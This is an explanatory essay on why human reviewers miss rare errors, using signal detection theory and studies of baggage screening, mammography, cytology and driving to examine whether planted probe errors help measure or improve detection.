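# Why human reviewers miss rare errors, and whether planted errors help them

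## Detection probability and how it is measured

About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, according to an estimate in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review. A radiologist therefore screens roughly 250 to 330 women without cancer for each woman who has it. Airport baggage screeners, production-line inspectors and people who check text or code from AI systems also look for rare problems among items that are nearly all fine.

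Psychologists have found that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. One remedy is to plant artificial errors among the real work and tell the reviewer immediately whether she caught each one. To judge whether this helps, we need to measure how well reviewers detect errors. The percentage of decisions a reviewer gets right is close to useless for this when errors are rare.

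### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error or, in a search task, a target such as a weapon or a tumour. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Laboratory experiments on visual search typically use 50%.

The reviewer either flags an item as faulty or passes it, and the item either contains an error or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe a reviewer who checks 10,000 items at a prevalence of 1%.

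| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty item | 69 hits | 31 misses | 100 |
| Correct item | 661 false alarms | 9,239 correct rejections | 9,900 |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of faulty items, here 69%. It is also the reviewer's detection probability: the chance that she flags an item, given that the item contains an error. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, here 31%. The false-alarm rate has a different denominator, the 9,900 correct items, and comes to 6.7%. (Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity". Psychologists use that word for something else, which comes up below.)

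This reviewer decides correctly on 9,308 of 10,000 items, or 93%, while someone who passed all 10,000 without looking would score 99%. Fewer than one in ten of the 730 items she flags contains an error, mostly because errors are rare. With 99 correct items for every faulty one, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

The hit rate avoids this problem but has another, because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says she recognises each one. She may have an excellent memory, or she may remember nothing and say yes to every face. The only way to find out is to show her some new faces too. Similarly, a reviewer's hit rate means little unless we also know how often she flags items that have nothing wrong with them.

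### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard method for interpreting the two rates together. Wixted traces it to an idea that Gustav Fechner published in 1860. The same weight does not feel equally heavy every time a person lifts it, because the nervous system adds random noise to the sensation. If two weights are close, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier, and a person who then picks the wrong weight is correctly reporting what she felt rather than guessing.

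The same idea applies to reviewing. Each item gives the reviewer some evidence that it is faulty, such as how odd a shadow looks or how wrong a sentence sounds. Faulty items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, and some correct items look worse than some faulty ones. A graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for correct items and one for faulty items. The reviewer cannot know which curve a given item came from, so she sets a cut-off and flags any item whose evidence exceeds it.

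Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) works through a case in which correct items average 0 on the scale of evidence, faulty items average 2, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, about 93% of faulty items fall above it (the hit rate), as do about 31% of correct items (the false-alarm rate). Raising the cut-off to 1.5 without changing the distributions lowers the hit rate to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, the same rates as in the table above. The reviewer then misses more than four times as many errors, although her ability to tell faulty items from correct ones has not changed.

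Two numbers separate her ability from her caution. The first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The other is the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.067) is −1.5. Her d′ is therefore 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and her c is −½ × (0.5 − 1.5) = +0.5.

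d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer can't tell faulty items from correct ones at all. c is the distance between her cut-off and the midpoint of the two curves. A positive c means that she wants more evidence before flagging, and so makes fewer flags of both kinds; a negative c means that she flags readily. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, and in their papers a cautious reviewer has a negative c.

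The gain from having both numbers is that the same fall in the hit rate can have quite different causes:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Reviewer becomes more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Reviewer becomes less able to tell | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In the bottom row, the faulty items have become harder to distinguish because their average has fallen from 2 to 1, while the cut-off has stayed at 0.5. The value of c still changes, because it is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which has moved. The two lower rows have the same hit rate, but better images or more training might help the reviewer who can no longer tell the items apart, and would do less for the one who has become cautious. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of industrial quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items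 as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion has moved, and remedies for that would fail if the cause were lost sensitivity.

Flagging more items catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If the reviewer in the first table went back to a cut-off of 0.5, she would catch about 24 more of her 100 faulty items and raise about 2,400 more false alarms, or roughly a hundred for each extra hit. The best cut-off depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

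d′ rests on assumptions that may not hold. It is independent of the reviewer's caution only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as especially doubtful, and they point out that plain flag-or-pass decisions can't be used to test it. For that, reviewers have to rate how sure they are. From such ratings a researcher can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the resulting curve. The area equals the chance that the reviewer, shown one faulty and one correct item side by side, would pick out the faulty one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to 0.92. If the two curves differ in width, a reviewer who merely changes her cut-off will appear to change in d′ as well, so small differences in d′ between rare and common errors deserve some suspicion.

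### The share of errors that escape, and their number

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of errors that escape her. How many errors escape is a separate matter, since it depends on how many there were to begin with:

errors that escape, per item reviewed = prevalence × (1 − hit rate)

The miss rate and the number of missed errors can move in opposite directions. In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search artificial baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that participants in that experiment missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 errors at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 errors at 1%. Each error is about four times likelier to be missed at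 the lower prevalence, but less than a tenth as many are missed because errors are fifty times rarer. Even with no reviewer, the 10 errors that would get through at 1% prevalence are fewer than the 35 missed at 50%.

At 1% prevalence, the higher miss rate lets 3 errors per 1,000 items escape, instead of the 0.7 that would have escaped had the rate stayed at 7%. The extra 2.3 result from the reviewer's poorer detection, and how much harm they do depends on the kind of error.

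A lower hit rate is probably not a problem when the errors are misprinted labels. Each misprint does a little harm, so the total harm depends on how many escape inspection. When a factory cuts its misprints from 50% to 1%, the reduction does far more good than its inspectors' lower hit rate undoes.

The share of errors missed matters more where a single miss can be catastrophic. If a screener misses 30% of bombs, a passenger carrying one has a 30% chance of getting it through, however few such passengers there are, and he may be more likely to try if he knows this. Similarly, the risk that a woman with a tumour goes home undiagnosed is the miss rate for tumours like hers, however many of the other women screened are healthy.

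The share also matters when an organisation relies on the reviewer as a safeguard against problems upstream. Suppose a supplier whose parts were faulty 1% of the time starts to send 10% faulty parts. An inspector who still misses 30% of the faulty parts lets through 30 per 1,000 parts inspected, while one who misses 7% lets through 7. When 1% of parts were faulty, the gap between the two inspectors was 2.3 per 1,000, and a manager who counted only escaped faults might never have noticed it.

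### Measuring detection in live work

Researchers distinguish several ways detection can fall. The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when errors are rare. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection the longer someone keeps watch, whatever the initial detection rate. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less once it has proved reliable. All three could affect a tired screener who works with a reliable machine and rarely sees a weapon, so a low hit rate alone doesn't identify the cause.

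The measures d′ and c cannot always distinguish lost sensitivity from greater caution. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe this problem for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a watch. Hits should fall in either case, but false alarms should rise if people lose sensitivity and fall if they become more cautious. In the usual vigilance tasks, however, people raise so few false alarms even at the start that the rate has almost no room to fall, so greater caution looks the same as lost sensitivity.

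A more basic problem in live work is that nobody knows about most misses when they happen. A later examination may reveal a missed tumour, but a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. Even with perfect records, samples are small because the errors are rare. Estimating a hit rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 faulty items. At three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would need to read the mammograms of about 23,000 women to see that many cancers.

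The formulas also fail when samples are small. A radiologist who sees four cancers and catches all four has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several adjustments. One adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty items and the number of correct items, before calculating the rates. Her hit rate then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Another replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of faulty items, and gives 87.5%. With so few errors, the choice of adjustment noticeably changes the result.

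Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty. A planted error is a known, artificial error that someone puts among the real work so that the reviewer's decision can be compared with the right answer. Experimenters also call them probe trials, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), or catch trials, as in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). They can be used to measure detection, and they may also change how the reviewer works if she learns the result each time. These two uses conflict because every planted error raises the prevalence that the reviewer experiences, and if prevalence affects detection, a large number of them will change the detection rate they are meant to measure.

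In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a member of a research team describes how they slipped known cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic. They added only one or two a week over nine months, which left prevalence almost unchanged. He cautions against reading the resulting miss rate as the hospital's overall performance, because the team had picked the cases specially for the study. The same caution applies to any planted errors, since somebody chose or made them. The hit rate on planted errors applies to real errors only so far as the two are alike and equally hard to find.

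## How far detection falls as errors become rarer

### Rare targets in the laboratory and in a phone game

Most later work on rare targets builds on an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%. Twelve people looked for a tool among other objects in images that imitated baggage X-rays, with semi-transparent grey photographs of the objects overlapping on a noisy background. At 1% prevalence, each person searched 2,000 images, only 20 of which contained a tool. That is very few for judging any one person, but the total for the group was about 240, and with that many, the rise in misses is far too large to be chance.

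Wolfe and colleagues also mixed targets of different frequencies in a single session. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. They found a target every few images, so long runs of empty images can't have made them less attentive. People seem to miss a particular kind of target more often when it is rare, even if targets in general are common.

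Laboratory studies struggle to test targets that appear in much less than 1% of images, because volunteers would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, puts the data at about 200 million trials. Players searched for 78 illegal items, from water bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time.

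Detection in the game rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this relation accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection. Under this relation, detection falls by as many percentage points when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%. The pattern can't continue forever, since a hit rate can't fall below zero, but it suggests that detection keeps getting worse as already rare errors become rarer.

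The game data compare different items, each with its own frequency, so some of the gap could come from the rare items being smaller or less familiar. People playing a game on a phone also have little reason to be thorough. I still expect frequency to explain a good part of a gap as large as 92% against 27%, especially since the mixed session in the laboratory showed an effect in the same direction. APS also quotes Mitroff as saying that his team had replicated the result several times, with data that had grown to roughly 1.5 billion trials.

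If detection depends on the frequency of each kind of target, the overall prevalence can understate the problem. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of women screened have cancer. Cancer has several signs, and one of them, a disturbance in the structure of the breast tissue called architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A radiologist could be good at finding the common signs but poor at finding this one, with little effect on her overall hit rate.

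### Professionals

Volunteers and game players lack a radiologist's training, and nobody is harmed when they miss something. Researchers in Boston and South Wales therefore tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. The cytologists judged sets of photographs in which either half showed abnormal cells or only 2% or 5% did. When abnormalities were rare, the share that the cytologists missed rose by 13 percentage points in Boston and 15 in South Wales.

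The cytologists were still judging test images, however. The breast-screening study from the end of the last section, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), measured detection during real clinical work.

Birdwell, a radiologist, picked 100 old mammograms. Fifty came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The other fifty showed cancers, including some that a radiologist had originally read as normal a year or two before screening found the disease. The team gave all 100 cases fictitious names and records and, over nine months, fed them into the ordinary queue of a hospital practice where 14 radiologists read screening mammograms in batches. Each case went to one radiologist. The extra cancers raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Radiologists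 learned that a case was planted when they tried to file an abnormal report on it, but not when they read a planted cancer as normal.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases now showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the practice as a whole had missed 15 of the 50 (30%) in the clinic.

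The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones. Its last column gives the fall in the hit rate on the z scale from the previous section. Tasks that differ in difficulty are easier to compare on this scale, because a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 17% is a bigger change on it than a rise from 30% to 40%.

| Reviewers and task | Prevalence, common and rare | Missed when common | Missed when rare | Fall in z(hit rate) |
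|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, artificial baggage | 50% and 1% | 7% | 30% | 0.95 |
| Cytologists in Boston, cells | 50% and 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Cytologists in South Wales, cells | 50% and 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% | 0.41 |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% and about 1% | 12% | 30% | 0.65 |

Misses roughly quadruple among the volunteers and roughly double among the professionals, so expertise doesn't eliminate the effect. The smaller increase among professionals may mean that training gives some protection, but the cytologists also faced a milder test, since their rare abnormalities were two to five times as common as the volunteers' rare tools.

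Harder images can't explain the radiologists' gap, because the cancers were the same in both settings. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, all six radiologists in the laboratory session found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. The seven are better evidence, because when six people look at a difficult image, one will often see the cancer by luck. The gap also remained when Evans and colleagues left out cases that the same radiologist had seen in both settings. The size of the prevalence effect is uncertain, though, because with only 50 cancers, the clinic's underlying miss rate on cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

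The larger problem is that a clinic and a laboratory differ in many ways besides prevalence. Evans and colleagues admit this, and argue that the radiologists should if anything have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. That seems right, but a false alarm in the clinic also brings a healthy woman back for more tests, whereas one in the laboratory has no such consequence. So a radiologist could reasonably flag more cases in the laboratory even if she had no idea how many cancers to expect.

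The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the hit rates, these false alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about +0.2 in the clinic, against a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.3 in the laboratory. So the radiologists were more cautious in the clinic, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. If only their caution had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have dropped to around 10%. The difference between 10% and 20% is five women out of 50, so this is weak evidence. Still, ordinary features of a working day, such as haste or interruptions, could have caused some of the misses.

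A cleaner experiment would raise prevalence to 50% in the clinic, but the radiologists would notice immediately. Evans and colleagues suggest planting cases among women already referred for further examination after screening, since cancer is much more common in that group. For now, the best support for their interpretation comes from the cytologists, who missed more when researchers changed the mix of images but not the task.

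### Studies that found no effect

Some studies of radiologists appear to contradict these findings. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in which 14 readers interpreted cases at different prevalences and rated their confidence about each case. Prevalence did not significantly affect the area under the curve of hits against false alarms.

Misses could rise sharply without changing this result, because the area doesn't depend on where a reader sets her cut-off. If she became much more reluctant to report cancer, she could miss many more cases and the area would stay the same.

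In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the 14 readers' data to see whether their confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. According to Evans and colleagues, they had, in a way that fits a change of criterion. The 2003 experiment is therefore good evidence that rarity doesn't damage a reader's ability to tell cases apart. It provides little evidence about how many cancers a reader would miss, because giving a rating doesn't require deciding whether to call a patient back.

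In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed only how many abnormal images radiologists expected. They showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images twice and told them before each viewing how many were abnormal, though the true number was always 15. According to *Radiology*, a Health Imaging news report on the study, the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that expectation had any effect on the radiologists' skill in interpreting images. They added that if this is right, laboratories could keep testing at high prevalence, which needs far fewer images.

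The radiologists did spend longer on normal images when they believed that more of the images were abnormal, though. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* compares these times in this study and a similar one by the same group. Radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they believed that 9 of the 30 images were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they believed that 22 were.

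The most likely explanation for the missing effect on accuracy is that being told a prevalence is different from experiencing it. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang that separated the two. They told people that targets would appear in either 50% or 10% of trials, and independently set the true figure at 50% or 10%. The error rate followed the true figure. As the banknote paper points out, people may not have believed what they were told, and other research has found that expectation matters somewhat. But in Reed and colleagues' study, half the images each radiologist saw were abnormal, and the lowest prevalence any of them was told was 30%. Cancer is much rarer than either figure in screening.

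*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that people, even novices, missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. This is harder to reconcile with the other results. An earlier, similar experiment by Wolfe's group, which also used several kinds of target at different frequencies, had found more misses for rare targets. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall.

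The arithmetic of signal detection makes this plausible. The reviewer in the previous section had a d′ of 2, and her miss rate rose from 7% to 31% when her c rose from −0.5 to +0.5. If the errors had been easier to see, giving her a d′ of 4, the same shift would have raised her miss rate only from 0.6% to 7%, which an experiment with few targets might not detect. On this account, rarity raises miss rates most for errors that are already hard to see, so a reviewer who reliably catches glaring errors may still miss many subtle ones.

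### Glances, faces and cells

People searching a bag or a mammogram can usually look for as long as they like, and might miss things because they stop too soon. Drivers often get only a glimpse. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a car braking suddenly or a pedestrian in the road. Sixteen licensed drivers completed the main experiment in two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 (4%) in the other. The drivers missed hazards at more than twice the rate when hazards were rare. Every clip was equally short, so the higher miss rate could not have come from looking for less time.

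In follow-up experiments, people could change an answer immediately after giving it, but they still missed more of the rare hazards, so the misses were not just slips of the finger. Misses also increased as prevalence fell from 10% to 1%. Warning people about the effect beforehand did not prevent it.

The same pattern appears in tasks that involve no search, such as checking whether the photograph on an identity card shows the person presenting it. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants rated pairs of faces on a six-point scale at three different rates of mismatch. As mismatches became rarer, participants correctly accepted more of the matching pairs but missed more of the mismatched ones, as Papesh and Goldinger had found earlier. The participants' criterion for accepting a pair shifted with the mismatch rate, but their ability to tell matches from mismatches changed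 much less.

Blast cells are immature blood cells whose presence in a blood sample can indicate leukaemia. According to Caruso and colleagues in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices became much more reluctant to report blast cells when these were rare, provided that they had feedback on their answers. Neither group shifted significantly without feedback.

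Feedback also mattered in the other two tasks. Kosovicheva and colleagues found that the effect of rarity in the road task depended on telling people after every clip whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching study that found the effect only with feedback. Laboratory figures may therefore not apply to real work, where a reviewer may never learn whether she was right. But the radiologists in the clinic got no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, and they still missed far more than in the laboratory. Either rarity can raise misses without immediate feedback, or something else about the clinic caused part of that gap.

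In some tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous patches blue. An inspector who behaved like this would start to flag trivial blemishes once serious faults became scarce, so she would raise more false alarms but wouldn't miss more faults.

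All of these tasks involve looking at pictures. Finding a wrong figure in a contract or a bug in a program also requires reading and reasoning, so the miss rates may differ from those for tools and tumours.

### Prevalence below 1%

Laboratories have hardly tested targets as rare as those in many of the tasks that motivate this research. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, most low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. Few were below 1%, the range that includes both breast screening and airport screening. This is mostly because testing rarer targets requires many more images. At the 0.3% prevalence of breast screening, a volunteer would need to search about 6,700 images to encounter the 20 targets that Wolfe's volunteers encountered in 2,000.

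Extrapolating from 2% to 0.3% requires a guess about the shape of the relation, and the available guesses give different results. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly in line with the gap in prevalence, measured in percentage points. If that holds, going from 2% to 0.3% should hardly matter, because the gap from 50% only grows from 48 points to 49.7. If the logarithmic relation from the phone game is right, the same step reduces detection as much as going from about 13% to 2%. The controlled experiments behind the first estimate have almost no data in the relevant range, while the phone game data cover it well but compare different items with one another.

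It is also unclear which prevalence a reviewer responds to. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, says that cancer might be present on about 0.5% of breast-screening images, while findings suspicious enough to need more tests might be present in 5–10% of cases. If a radiologist's caution depends on how often she sees suspicious findings, the prevalence she faces is at or just above the range that laboratories have tested most. Her caution might instead depend on how often she sees each particular sign of cancer. For architectural distortion, that prevalence is below 0.05%, and the best evidence on how well people detect anything that rare comes from a phone game.

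## What changes in the reviewer's search and judgement

A reviewer can miss an error because she judged it acceptable, never looked at it, or pressed the key for "nothing here" too quickly. Experiments on rare targets have produced evidence for all three causes, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. The answer affects the choice of remedy, since asking for a second look at doubtful items, for instance, does nothing about errors the reviewer never saw.

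### How much evidence to demand

Reviewers should be somewhat more reluctant to report a problem when problems are rare. Suppose a shadow on an image could be a tumour or nothing. If half of all images show tumours, the reviewer should take the shadow seriously. If only one in a hundred does, healthy images with shadows like this greatly outnumber images where the shadow is a tumour, so it is probably harmless.

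Signal detection theory turns this into an exact rule. The reviewer should flag an item when passing it has the higher expected cost. That depends on the prevalence, p, and on how much more often faulty items than correct ones give the amount of evidence she sees. When both curves are normal and equally wide, this likelihood ratio is e^(d′x), where x is the distance of the evidence above the midpoint between the curves. So she should flag the item if

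p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for the x at which the two sides are equal gives the best criterion:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The table works this out for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
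| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If 1% of items contain errors, and a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the best reviewer misses nine errors in ten. On 10,000 items she makes about 95 mistakes, 90 of them misses. Moving her cut-off back to the midpoint would reduce the misses to 16 but add nearly 1,600 false alarms.

Few organisations think that missing a tumour or bomb is only as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, this exactly offsets the 99 correct items for every faulty one, and the best hit rate to aim for returns to 84%. The organisation then has to accept that the reviewer flags about 17% of everything she sees. A reviewer who simply tries to be right as often as possible will treat both errors as equally bad, so she can rationally miss faults that the organisation would want her to flag.

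The formula also divides by d′, so a reviewer who can tell items apart well has less reason to be cautious. With a d′ of 4, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best hit rate at 1% prevalence is 80% rather than 10%. Better images or training would therefore raise the hit rate even if she cared no more about misses than before.

People do shift their criterion in this direction, though perhaps not as far as the formula's optimum. In Fleck and Mitroff's (2007) *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ten people looked for a tool among grey photographs of toys, clothes, birds and other objects. They missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. For someone with that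 d′ who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best c rises by about 1.05 between 50% and 2% prevalence, whereas these people's rose by about 0.8. The calculation rests on only 17 false alarms, so the near-constant d′ may be partly luck.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger body of data. They pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. They measured the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of scores among participants. Psychologists usually call a g of 0.8 large.

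| | Pooled g, medium minus low prevalence | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in future studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The minus sign for the criterion means people were more cautious when targets were rare. The effect on sensitivity was not statistically significant, which makes rarity a less likely explanation for the apparent loss of sensitivity among the radiologists in the breast-screening clinic, and haste or interruptions a more likely one. The criterion shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between searches with and without tight time limits.

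The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and a test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). Researchers may have left small or null results unpublished, or the small studies may have used tasks that produce larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues favour the second explanation because results varied widely between tasks. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data.

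Perfect scores create another problem. Where Caruso and colleagues worked from raw data, they handled these scores with the (n − 0.5)/n adjustment described earlier, which makes the result depend on the number of items. Someone who answers perfectly on 100 targets and 100 empty images (50% prevalence) gets a c of 0. If she then answers perfectly on 20 targets and 980 empty images (2% prevalence), her c is about +0.7, although she has not become more cautious. If she misses some targets but raises no false alarms, the adjustment can also inflate her d′ at the lower prevalence and hide a real loss of sensitivity. The adjustment can't explain why people miss more rare targets, but it may make the change look more confined to c than it is.

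### When to stop looking

In a search task, c summarises the reviewer's final answers, each of which follows many smaller decisions. A baggage screener decides whether each object she inspects is a knife, and when she has looked enough. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects both kinds of decision. In their model, a decision criterion sets how much evidence she needs before calling an object a target, and a separate quitting threshold sets how long she searches before declaring the bag clean. When targets are rare, she demands more evidence about each object and gives up sooner.

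Wolfe and Van Wert drew on response times as well as errors. People's criterion and the time they took to answer that no target was present changed with prevalence, but their d′ and the time they took to find a target did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a single overall criterion could not account for these results.

People seem to decide when to quit searching partly by how long finding a target usually takes. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments that tracked people's eyes and added a target to the display partway through a search, to control how soon people could find it. When targets turned up after two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds sooner than in ordinary searches. They also looked at fewer objects than when targets turned up after four seconds. A reviewer who mostly finds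 obvious errors may similarly learn to stop before she reaches the subtle ones.

Eye-tracking can also distinguish targets that a person never looked at from those she looked at and rejected. Peltier and Becker did this in an experiment at 10% prevalence. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had never looked directly at the target in 76% of misses, and in the rest had looked at it but failed to report it. People miss some common targets without looking at them too, so the 76% is not the share of the *increase* in misses that early quitting causes. Still, the same work found that people examined fewer objects before giving up when targets were rare. They also spent less time looking at each harmless object and more at each target, as if they expected every object to be harmless and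 took longer to conclude otherwise.

Early quitting alone doesn't fit the signal detection results very well. A reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% has a d′ of 3.7. If she starts to inspect only three quarters of each image, she loses about a quarter of her hits and a quarter of her false alarms, and her d′ falls to 3.0. If early quitting were the only change in most experiments, the pooled d′ would probably have fallen noticeably. A stricter criterion for each object would lower false alarms further and bring d′ back up, so the two changes together fit the results better than either alone.

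Slowing people down has not reliably reduced misses either. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have waited before starting to search, which would have satisfied the rule without making the search more thorough.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. On a quarter of the searches, participants then reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered. The statistical models that best predicted accuracy on displays with a target included mind wandering but no effect of prevalence. Other models fitted almost as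 well, however, so Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too.

The paper's title claims too much. Mind wandering can explain a difference between the two groups only if it is more common in one of them, and the best-fitting model for targets included no such difference. Mind wandering also made people slower to declare a display empty, while low prevalence made them faster. Mind wandering may well cause some misses, especially over long runs of empty displays, but it can't explain why people stop searching early.

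### Slips of the finger

A person who has answered "no target" fifty times in a row may press that key before she has taken in what she sees. Fleck and Mitroff tested this by giving another ten people an extra key, which they could press during a search to reverse their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 10% at both 10% and 2% prevalence. In their first answers, they had missed 27% at 2% prevalence. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. Nobody gave the participants feedback, so they must have noticed these errors themselves.

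Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect misses when people can correct themselves. But they tested only ten people, with 20 rare tools each, so they could easily have overlooked a real rise from 4% to 10%. False alarms in this group fell from 0.80% to 0.03%, which suggests people still became more cautious. Still, the correction key clearly removed most of the extra misses in this task, so many of them were slips rather than failures to see.

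*Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) compared an easy search, for a horizontal line among vertical ones, with a harder search among letter-like shapes. In both, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Making people wait before they answered removed this effect in the easy search but not in the harder one. Wolfe's group later let people correct their answers while searching realistic X-ray images of luggage, and the effect persisted.

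A correction key should help most when the reviewer makes rapid, repetitive decisions about errors that are easy to see. Participants in the tool search took less than three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff estimate that baggage inspection takes three to five seconds. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, which makes slips much less likely.

### Watching a display that never ends

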